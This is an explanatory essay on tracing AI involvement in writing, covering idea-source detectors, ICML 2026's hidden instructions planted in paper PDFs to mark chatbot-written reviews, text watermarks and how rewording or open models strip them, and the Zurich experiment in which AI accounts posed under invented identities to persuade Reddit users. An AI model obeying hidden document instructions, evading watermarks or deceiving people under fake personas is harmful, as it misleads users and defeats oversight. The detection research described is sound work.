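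The more useful result for an overseer is that models' reasoning on problems they got wrong was almost as coherent as people's reasoning on problems they got right. Models' average coherence score was about 1.76 when they were wrong and 1.94 when they were right. People's scores differed much more, averaging 1.02 when they were wrong and 1.81 when they were right. People also talked more about their own limits when they were failing, and some said they were bad at this type of problem.

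A teacher who has learned to treat muddled reasoning as a sign of a wrong answer would therefore miss many of a model's mistakes. In the models, failure to check steps was a better warning sign. Their average score for verifying steps was 0.79 when they were right and 0.21 when they were wrong. Part of that difference may come from the type of problem, because models also checked their work less on open-ended problems, whose answers are harder to confirm.

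## Human ideas in AI words, and AI ideas in human words

On 24 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion article in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury Secretary for intervening in the bond market. An economist then posted a result from Pangram that labelled the whole article AI-written. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* reports that Druckenmiller told a reporter "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator. He said "It's my message", denied that AI had written "the whole thing", and said that he had rejected many of its suggestions.

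Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, replied that what matters is whether an article "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal found no breach of its policies and added no note about AI to the article. Gigot holds his own staff to a stricter rule. He later explained that both the ideas and the words of staff columns must be the writer's own, according to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

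Earlier that month, the Financial Times had added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann. AI had condensed his longer draft before he submitted it, and the newspaper bans AI from the writing process. If the draft was his own work, Hausmann would have satisfied Gigot's rule for outside contributors, which concerns who had the ideas rather than who wrote the prose. Rajendhran and colleagues observe that many newer policies, including those of the publisher Springer Nature and the ICLR 2027 conference, also depend on who had the ideas.

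Gigot also said that nobody could doubt the article was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". This is a weaker claim than the first, because a person can sincerely agree with an argument that a chatbot suggested. The Journal's long relationship with Druckenmiller is good evidence of what he believes, but poor evidence of who came up with each point. Gigot didn't offer chat logs or drafts, which would have been better evidence.

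### How IdeaLens works

IdeaLens, which Rajendhran and colleagues released in October 2026, is a detector that tries to identify who had a document's ideas, whoever wrote the words. The main obstacle to building it was that nobody has a large collection of documents labelled by who had the ideas. The researchers instead used labels for wording, and hid the wording from the detector:

1. They collected a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled either entirely human or entirely AI.
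2. A language model turned each document into an outline, typically with 12 to 16 items. Each item has a role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description of its content. The outline of Druckenmiller's article, for example, starts with an "event account" of a Treasury announcement, followed by an "evaluation" that calls it a policy error.
3. Another model paraphrased each outline to remove phrases copied from the document.
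4. The researchers fine-tuned an open model to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline alone.
5. They set the threshold so that IdeaLens flagged 1% of a separate set of 80,000 human documents.

By step 4 most of the original wording is gone, so the model has to predict the label mainly from the document's content. The researchers also trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. ProseLens behaves like an ordinary detector, so the difference in IdeaLens must come from the outlines.

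Paraphrasing may not have removed all the style, because Pangram could still partly separate the paraphrased outlines of human documents from those of AI documents. Its AUROC was 0.73 on the outlines, compared with 0.94 on the documents themselves. But IdeaLens reached 0.995 on the same outlines, so any leftover style that Pangram can detect explains little of IdeaLens's success.

### AI documents written from human plans

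In the first test, the researchers took 237 human-written documents and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models write new versions from six prompts, each revealing more of the original document's plan than the last. They repeated the process with plans from 263 AI-written documents. The table shows the share of new documents that each detector flagged.

| What the model received | IdeaLens, human plans | Pangram 4, human plans | IdeaLens, AI plans |
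|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document and topic | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Also the genre, audience and tone | 91% | 100% | 99% |
| Also the main theme | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Also the order of the roles | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Theme and full outline | 24% | 98% | 99% |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 7% | 92% | 99% |

The last column shows that IdeaLens doesn't simply treat a detailed prompt as a sign of human thinking. The topic is the same in every row, so IdeaLens can't be relying only on which subjects AI tends to write about.

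The biggest drop comes when the prompt first includes the individual points. If a person gives a chatbot a thesis and a structure and lets it fill in the supporting points, IdeaLens usually flags the result. IdeaLens flagged Druckenmiller's article with a score of 98.3%, above its threshold of 86.3%. The score isn't the chance that AI supplied the ideas, because that chance also depends on how common articles with AI-supplied ideas are. Rajendhran and colleagues also caution that the score isn't direct evidence of how he wrote the article. Even if the flag is correct, Druckenmiller could have supplied the central argument and the AI many of the supporting points.

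The 7% figure comes from a favourable test, because the model followed an outline in the same form that IdeaLens extracts. Most people's notes are sketchier. In one collection of peer reviews, the average AI score was 68.5% for reviews that a model wrote from a reviewer's notes, 77.1% for reviews that a model wrote from the paper alone, and 4.1% for human reviews that a model had polished. A reviewer who lists three faults and has a chatbot write them up may therefore look much like one who contributed nothing.

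IdeaLens is much better when the person's ideas are already complete. In 12 tests where a model polished, rewrote or wrote up a person's ideas, IdeaLens flagged an average of 5.3% of the documents, while Pangram 4 flagged 56.2%.

### Human stories written from AI plans

The 50 stories by computer science students and faculty, mentioned in the background section, test whether detectors flag AI ideas in human words. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the original short stories, and the 17 human writers received only outlines of them. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories, or 68% (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), and Pangram 4 flagged four, or 8%. Both detectors flagged nearly all of the AI originals.

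Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens missed, 12 had speculative or fantasy elements. In the missed stories, the writers had generally followed the outlines but added events or details about the invented world. These misses may not all be mistakes, since the additions were the writers' own ideas.

Some of the evidence was also fairly superficial. The outlines contained names that AI models tend to use, such as Mara for a character and Bellweather for a town. Replacing the names of people and places with random ones lowered the average AI score from 79.8% to 69.4%.

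The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the 50 stories are not fully independent. The writers produced about three each, and one model supplied every plot. Short fiction is also a poor guide to how well IdeaLens would work on a colleague's report, and the stories are the study's only dataset in which people wrote from scratch using an AI's ideas.

### False positives and the marks of AI ideas

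Across 19 collections of ordinary human writing, IdeaLens wrongly flagged 0.6% of documents on average. It flagged one of about 10,000 web pages from 2019, and 0.4% of 3,909 essays by English learners.

An organisation that allows AI writing should pay more attention to the 5.3% rate at which IdeaLens flags human ideas in AI prose. If colleagues use AI to write 1,000 analyses, and AI also supplies the ideas for 100 of them, IdeaLens would flag 91 of those 100 at its average detection rate of 91%. It would also flag about 48 of the other 900, so only about 66% of its flags would be correct.

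The detection rate could easily be lower in practice. IdeaLens detected 65% to 92% of AI-generated peer reviews, depending on the collection, and 51% to 79% of stories by four models released after its training data was collected.

To find out what IdeaLens responds to, the researchers analysed its scores for 90,000 outline items. Items with high AI scores tended to contain details that could apply to any similar subject, or specific-looking numbers and methods that nobody could use or check. They also tended to overstate their conclusions and leave out drawbacks. For example, an AI review praised a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", while a human reviewer complained that a camera's memory card couldn't be reached when the camera was on a tripod.

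Many people write vague and overconfident analyses without AI help. IdeaLens may be more likely to flag their work, even though the ideas are their own.

Human and AI documents also differ in structure, as human and AI proofs do. When the researchers gave IdeaLens only the sequence of roles, its AUROC fell to 0.60, and they concluded that it relies mainly on content. But a smaller model that they trained on the roles alone reached 0.91.

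### Labels that record wording

The training labels are the weakest part of the method. They record who wrote the words, and the researchers assumed that the ideas came from the same source. If a person wrote up a chatbot's ideas, the training data labels those ideas as human. If a chatbot polished a person's essay heavily enough for Pangram to classify it as AI-written, the data labels the person's ideas as AI. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledged this problem but did not measure how much it reduces accuracy.

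IdeaLens has therefore learned what AI-written web pages tend to contain, and its flags are statistical guesses about where a person's ideas came from. A verdict can also change from one run to the next, because the language model doesn't always extract the same outline. When the researchers repeated the extraction five times, only 52.5% of documents near the threshold got the same verdict every time, compared with 94% of randomly chosen documents from the same collections.

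Independent evidence from peer review suggests that the task is harder than it looks. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) had three models polish human reviews, expand a few human criticisms into full reviews, or write reviews from the submitted paper alone. GPT-4o then labelled each AI-written sentence as human, AI or hybrid, depending on how much of its meaning followed from what the person had written. Detectors initially had an F1 score of about 90% (F1 falls with both misses and false alarms). The score dropped to about 60% after the researchers rewrote the AI-written sentences to remove cues in the wording.

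Much of the early success therefore came from wording. However, the rewriting may also have removed some ideas, since its strongest version deleted recommendations and evaluations, a large part of what a reviewer contributes. A single sentence also contains far less evidence than the full outline that IdeaLens uses, so the two results are compatible.

Even when the models were asked only to polish a review, GPT-4o classified 5% to 9% of the resulting sentences as having no basis in the original. Some of these classifications may be wrong, but a colleague who asks a chatbot to tidy up an analysis may get back a few points that weren't in it.

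Zou and colleagues also found differences that a human reader could look for. Human insights drew on knowledge from outside the paper 28% of the time, compared with 3% for AI insights. Human reviewers also offered independent judgements more often (29% compared with 11%). Most AI insights either restated something in the paper or could have applied to almost any paper in the field. However, the models had only the paper, and a model with web search might bring in more outside knowledge.

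In November 2026, Desai and colleagues found that three leading general-purpose models identified the source of ideas with 89% to 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for IdeaLens.

### Whether people can tell whose idea it was

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers can tell if a text's ideas came from a person or an AI when the wording offers no clues. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 experts reviewed human and AI research ideas without knowing which were which, and rated the AI ideas as more novel. Those ratings measure quality, not whether the experts could tell which ideas came from AI. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that an original idea came from a person.

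The evidence is better on whether people can identify the source of their own ideas. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants had to use a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI.

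| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |

When participants put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs, perhaps because they took having written the sentence as a sign that they had thought of the idea. They also overestimated how often they were right about whose idea it was, by 12% on average.

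People probably remember where an important analysis came from better than they remember the sources of 40 short suggestions about problems someone else chose. Some of the ideas labelled as AI may also have been partly the participants' own, because the software made participants paste the chatbot's text even if they had suggested the idea to the chatbot.

### Judging a colleague's analysis

A colleague's honest statement that an idea was theirs is useful but limited evidence. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, participants who had written the sentence themselves claimed the idea 92% of the time when it was theirs and 62% of the time when it came from AI, so a claim multiplied the odds that the idea was theirs by only about 1.5. When AI had written the sentence, they claimed the idea 64% of the time when it was theirs and 21% when it came from AI, so a claim multiplied the odds by about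 3. An honest claim was therefore stronger evidence when AI had written the words, even though AI wording tends to make overseers suspicious.

Records made during the work are better evidence than memory. A chat log can show whether the colleague or the chatbot raised a point first, and dated notes can show what the colleague thought before opening the chatbot. According to To Vima, Gigot doubts that newspapers could sensibly question every contributor about chatbot use. A manager with five analysts can question them much more easily, especially if the manager asks everyone to keep records before any dispute arises. The manager could use a flag from IdeaLens to help decide whose records to read first, but the flag can't establish who came up with the ideas.

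The manager also needs to decide which ideas must be the analyst's own. It may be enough for the analyst to supply the main judgement and let AI suggest supporting points, but IdeaLens would probably flag that work. If the rule covers every point, the manager should say so in advance.

Questioning the analyst about rejected alternatives or weak assumptions tests whether they understand the analysis, not whether they thought of it. Someone who has studied an AI's argument carefully could answer well. That may be fine if the manager only needs a sound analysis from someone who can take responsibility for it. It is a problem if the manager wants independent opinions, because two analysts who got their ideas from the same model could both convincingly defend the same mistake.

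## Peer review at ICML 2026 and hidden marks in text

A conference with thousands of reviewers needs evidence of AI use other than the reviewers' own accounts. For ICML 2026, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a chatbot asked to review a paper would leave a secret mark in its answer.

### Why reviewers had two policies

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' November 2025 survey of people who had reviewed for the previous conference. About 40% strongly preferred to review under a complete ban on language models, and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed limited use. About half wanted the ban for reviews of their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people invited replied, so each figure could easily be ten percentage points out. Still, any single rule would clearly have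 put off many reviewers.

The organisers therefore offered both. Policy A banned language models throughout reviewing, except for accidental use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. Policy B mainly restricts where the ideas in a review come from, while Policy A also restricts where the wording comes from.

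About 70% of respondents said they were likely to polish their reviews with a model, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them. But allowing polishing made enforcement harder because, as Agarwal and colleagues recognised, detecting AI wording can't show that a reviewer broke a rule that permits it.

Authors chose whether to require Policy A for their papers, and reviewers said which policy they wanted or that they would accept either. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had picked it or accepted either. Authors had to nominate one of themselves for each paper as a "reciprocal reviewer". Reviewers weren't completely free to choose, because those whose own papers required Policy A had to be willing to follow it. ICML also warned that it might reject submissions from anyone who broke their assigned policy.

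### Two phrases out of 170,000

The organisers adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). One of its authors, Nihar Shah, was ICML's scientific integrity chair. Agarwal and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a person reading it, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
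4. They searched the reviews of that paper for its two phrases.
5. A person inspected every match, to make sure that the reviewer wasn't simply pointing out the hidden instruction.

The number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{170{,}000 \times 169{,}999}{2} \approx 14.4 \text{ billion}$$

so the chance that the organisers drew any particular pair is about one in 14.4 billion. A human review that happened to contain exactly two dictionary phrases would therefore match its paper's pair less than once in ten billion times.

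A longer review might contain more of the phrases by chance. Nine phrases make 36 pairs, which raises the chance of a false match to about one in 400 million. If 40,000 human reviews each contained nine phrases, they would contain 1.44 million pairs, and the chance of even one false match would be at most 1.44 million divided by 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. Those inputs are invented to reproduce the 0.0001 that Agarwal and colleagues give for all the Policy A reviews together.

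This guarantee doesn't depend on how people write, because the organisers drew a separate random pair for each paper. An unusual style would therefore hardly raise the risk of a false match, and a second match adds real evidence, unlike a second flag from a stylistic detector.

Marks chosen from a smaller set need more careful statistics. One mark that Rao and colleagues tested is an invented citation at the start of the review, with a random surname and year, chosen from 109,989 possibilities. If an organiser checks 10,000 reviews and accepts a 1% chance of making any false accusation, the Bonferroni correction, the usual one for running many tests, allows each review a risk of one in a million. The chance that a review matches the citation by accident is one in 109,989, which is above that limit, so the organiser could never flag anybody.

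Rao and colleagues instead count how many of the 10,000 reviews start with any citation from the list. If no more than 1,099 do (1% of 109,989), the organiser can flag every review that has its own paper's citation, and the total risk stays below 1%. If more do, the software sets aside some reviews or citations until the count is low enough.

In experiments, models included the invented citation in 98.6% of reviews on average, and the test produced no false positives across more than 10,000 reviews. Over 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them, probably because paraphrasing changes wording but tends to leave names and dates alone.

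The researchers also tried several ways to hide the instruction. The simplest was white text on a white page. Another was a font that displays one letter in place of another, so a person sees a harmless line about the conference while software reads the instruction.

### What the organisers found, and what they could not see

Agarwal and colleagues report that 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, contained the phrases. These reviews came from 506 reviewers, who had all agreed not to use language models. The share among Policy A reviews must have been higher than 1%, because the total includes Policy B reviews.

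The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers those reviewers represented, about 2% of submissions. Fifty-one reviewers had marks in more than half of their reviews. The organisers deleted everything those 51 had written and removed them from the reviewer pool.

These numbers are a minimum. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If reviewers' chatbots followed it 80% of the time, the 795 matches would imply about 1,000 reviews of the kind the method can catch.

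Hidden instructions can't catch most other kinds of AI use. A reviewer might find and delete the instruction, or edit out an odd phrase before submitting. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paper's faults and then writes the review by hand would also escape detection, even though the judgement came from the model. The method was public for almost all of the review period, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it may have caught only "the most egregious and careless uses". It may catch fewer people next time, because reviewers now know about it and developers have good reasons to train models to ignore hidden commands in documents.

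A match is strong evidence that a model read the marked PDF and contributed to the review, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. A reviewer who wrote their own assessment, then uploaded it with the paper and asked for better English, could get the two phrases back in the polished version. That would violate Policy A but not Policy B, so the hidden phrases would be poor evidence of a Policy B violation.

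### Rejecting a paper because of a review

The penalty is harder to defend than the evidence. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organisers reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects their duties, "regardless of the merit of the submission". In this case they rejected only the papers for which the offender was the reciprocal reviewer, but most papers in the field have several authors, so a student could have a year's work rejected because a co-author pasted somebody else's paper into a chatbot. ICML accepts this kind of consequence in its guidance to research group leaders, whose papers it may reject for abuse of the review system even if they didn't know about it.

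The penalties were also oddly proportioned. One marked review was enough to get a reviewer's own paper rejected, but the organisers removed reviewers only if more than half of their reviews were marked. The organisers did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so a conscientious reviewer who wanted help with English faced the same penalty as one who hadn't read the paper. Reviewers now have an obvious reason to ask for Policy B next year, and that would leave fewer reviewers for authors who want no AI involved.

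On the other hand, deleting a review is almost no penalty for a dishonest reviewer. The reciprocal system requires good reviewing in return for considering a paper, and the 398 reviewers had agreed to the rule and been warned of the penalty. Some of the authors they reviewed had required Policy A because they didn't want anyone to give their unpublished work to a language model, and deleting the review can't undo that.

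A strong penalty for the reviewer therefore seems reasonable, but even perfect evidence against the reviewer is not evidence against their co-authors. Barring the reviewer from submitting to the next conference would punish the same conduct and harm current co-authors less.

### The estimate that AI wrote 21% of ICLR reviews

ICLR 2026 had more permissive rules. Reviewers could use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. But submitting a review written entirely by a model could violate the conference's code of ethics.

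In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) applied Pangram's EditLens classifier to every review. EditLens sorts texts into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI in more than half.

Emi works for the company that sells the detector, but he also tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT. EditLens labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 heavily edited. Even if it had wrongly labelled one in 10,000 of the roughly 60,000 other reviews from 2026, that would account for only six of the 15,899.

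How often EditLens mistakes a heavily edited human review for a fully generated one matters more, but the 2022 reviews don't show this because hardly anyone was editing reviews with AI then. Some of the 15,899 reviews may have come from people who wrote their own criticisms and asked a model to expand them, so the 21% figure is better evidence about who wrote the prose than about who judged the papers.

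Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which Emi takes as evidence that reviewers outsourced their judgement to AI as well as their wording. If AI had only improved the wording, he reasons, the scores would have been the same. But reviewers who rely on AI may differ in other ways, such as being more lenient when short of time. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* also notes that earlier analyses found AI-generated reviews to be harsher.

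ICLR's 21% and ICML's 1% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that promises nearly eliminated AI reviews. ICML looked for a planted phrase, only among people who had agreed to a ban, and missed anyone who took basic precautions. EditLens checked every ICLR review for AI prose. The two conferences' real rates may or may not be much closer than these figures suggest.

### Whether authors and chairs noticed unaided

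Some authors did notice signs of AI writing in their reviews. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Graham Neubig grew suspicious of reviews that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and requested unusual statistical analyses. He couldn't prove that AI had written them, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan the whole conference for AI-written text. Pangram's chief executive replied the next day.

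Other authors received blatantly AI-written reviews. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes one reviewer who pasted in the chatbot's introductory remarks along with its questions, and another who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the model couldn't see the figures.

These examples show that authors can recognise careless AI reviews, but not how often they do. People share the obvious cases, and nobody appears to have counted how many of the 15,899 reviews had made an author suspicious before Pangram published its results. The authors also had an advantage over most readers, because they knew their own papers well enough to spot a criticism that made no sense.

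ICLR (2026) reports that human judgement alone could not have consistently found the problematic reviews among more than 75,000. The organisers ran two detectors and, when both labelled a review entirely AI-generated, emailed the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. Area chairs treated the label as one consideration in judging whether the review was poor. Reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews lose their place in future reviewer pools.

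ICLR also checked submitted papers for references to publications that don't exist. Software searched for these references, and at least three people checked each flagged paper before the organisers rejected it. The software made many mistakes, for example with foreign titles translated into English. But this fault is easier to prove because anyone can check whether a publication exists, and an invented reference is a serious fault whether a person or a model wrote it.

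### How a watermark changes a model's word choices

ICML could mark its reviews only because it controlled the PDFs. A forum moderator has no document to hide an instruction in. A company that runs a language model can watermark everything the model writes by changing how its software picks words.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple text watermark in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" lists, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees no obvious preference for particular words. A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words in the text.

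If each list contains half the vocabulary, about half the words in an unmarked text will be green by chance. A z-score, as in Burrows's Delta, measures how far the actual count exceeds that:

$$z = \frac{G - N/2}{\sqrt{N/4}}$$

where *N* is the number of words and *G* is the number of green ones. Suppose that a text has 200 words, of which 130 are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The z-score is 30/7.07, or 4.2, and an unmarked text would score that high only about once in 90,000 times.

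The test is much weaker on short texts. A 40-word comment with the same share of green words, 26 of 40, has a z-score of only 1.9, which about one unmarked comment in 35 would reach. Testing many texts requires a stricter threshold, because a conference that tested 75,000 human reviews at a threshold of 4.2 should expect about one false accusation. The calculation also assumes that the text doesn't repeat itself much, since counting a repeated phrase means counting the same evidence twice.

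### SynthID-Text

A watermark that makes some words more likely could make the writing worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids most of this problem by changing only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google has used it on Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of the same method, and that this family of methods goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

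SynthID-Text holds a small knockout tournament for each word. Take Anthropic's example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", and suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. In a single round, the software works as follows:

1. It draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities. They are the same word 52% of the time and different words 48% of the time.
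2. The key and the preceding words give each word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance decides a tie.

The winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time if the candidates are different words, and half the time if they are the same word. Overall, the winner scores 1 in 62% of cases (0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.5), compared with 50% for text written without the key. A detector can test for that excess just as it tests for green words. The key is equally likely to favour either word, so across many sentences "overcast" still appears 60% of the time. The real system runs several rounds per word, which strengthens the signal.

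Text is hard to mark where only one word makes sense, because both candidates will be that word and the key can't affect the choice. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where any other second word would be wrong. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays.

Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from other users'. Critics of Claude's watermark still argued that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 *tokens* (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter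 #109*).

### What a watermark can't establish

A watermark has a large advantage over a stylistic detector because a person who happens to write like Claude doesn't have Claude's key, so their style should not make a false match more likely. But a match is weak evidence of whose ideas a text contains. If a scientist writes a paper in Czech and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every English word. If Claude only corrects the scientist's grammar, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected.

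The absence of a watermark is even weaker evidence. Each company has its own key, so a test for Claude's watermark can't detect text from Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists current Claude models and many older ones as watermarked, but Anthropic's detector is in private preview for certain groups, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A university can apply for access, but a volunteer forum moderator may not qualify.

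Rewriting removes the evidence gradually. If someone rewords the 200-word text above so that only half its words still carry the signal, the expected number of green words falls from 130 to 115. The z-score falls to 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that a model without a watermark can do the rewording. He adds that this might make the text worse, because the user doesn't know which words carry the signal and has to change many of them. By contrast, a reviewer who spots one of ICML's two phrases can delete it in a second.

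Open models are a bigger problem because the software that picks the words adds the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can use software that doesn't add one. The people most determined to deceive an overseer can therefore avoid the watermarks that an honest user gets when asking Claude for a translation.

### Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act

Companies are adding watermarks now largely because of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Article 50 gives separate duties to *providers*, who supply AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them.

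Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A grammar checker, for example, needn't mark an essay after correcting its commas. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

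Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, and AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Commission says such text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A website that publishes a chatbot's news summaries without review must therefore label them even if it names an editor.

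| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission published the final code of practice on marking and labelling |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 |
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and gave older systems extra time |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 began to apply, including the marking duty for new systems |
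| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty began to apply to systems already on the market before August |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out the two deadlines for marking. According to the law firm Cobalt, nobody has to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible.

The duties in Article 50 are binding, but signing the code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while others have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list, though they may mark their text in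 some other way.

The exception for edited text resembles the Wall Street Journal's defence of Druckenmiller's article, because both depend on who takes responsibility for the words rather than who wrote them. If a European newspaper's editors reviewed such an article and took responsibility for it, the newspaper would probably not have to tell readers that AI had written it. The AI provider would still have to mark the text, so someone with the right detector might find out anyway if enough of the model's wording survived the editing.

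## Reddit debates and letters to public officials

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI text to test how well language models persuade people who don't know an AI is involved.

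The researchers describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they later withdrew:

1. Software selected new posts that needed no knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions.
2. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
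3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The draft covers 1,061 posts because the experiment was still running when the researchers wrote it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

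Many comments relied on invented identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in a public archive of the experiment. The model labelled 42.9% of them as claiming a personal, professional or demographic identity.

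Their headline figure, that 67.2% of comments adopted or targeted an identity, is less informative. They counted one comment as targeting the other person's identity when it only mentions American tourists and Europeans in a discussion of international relations.

### Who noticed the accounts

The researchers wrote that members "never raised concerns" that an AI had written the comments, and took this to confirm that people struggle to tell AI text from human text. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and informed members on 26 April.

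The members' silence is weak evidence, though. The forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations against other members, and the moderators reassured people that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking it. Someone who suspected an AI might have said nothing or stopped replying. Nobody asked members to judge who had written the comments, so the experiment gives no detection rate to compare with those from reading tests.

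Reddit itself shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow-banned account can still post, but nobody else in the forum sees its posts. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Reddit didn't know that the accounts belonged to a study.

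Reddit hasn't explained how it detected the accounts. Its safety teams look for inauthentic accounts in general, so they probably identified these by their behavior rather than their writing. The 13 accounts that remained were able to argue with members for months.

The researchers estimated that those 13 wrote 10 to 15 posts a day, compared with about 7,000 for the whole forum. At 15 a day, they wrote about 0.2% of posts. If everyone else was human and an ordinary reader with the 59% accuracy from *TURING* flagged posts as AI-written, only about 0.3% of those flags would be correct. Even for one of Russell's experts, the figure would be about 3%.

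### How persuasive the comments were

The table shows how often replies earned a delta, according to the draft.

| Replies | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personal information made no clear difference. The model trained to sound like the forum's successful members was the least persuasive of the three, so the traits that help a comment blend in may differ from those that make it persuasive.

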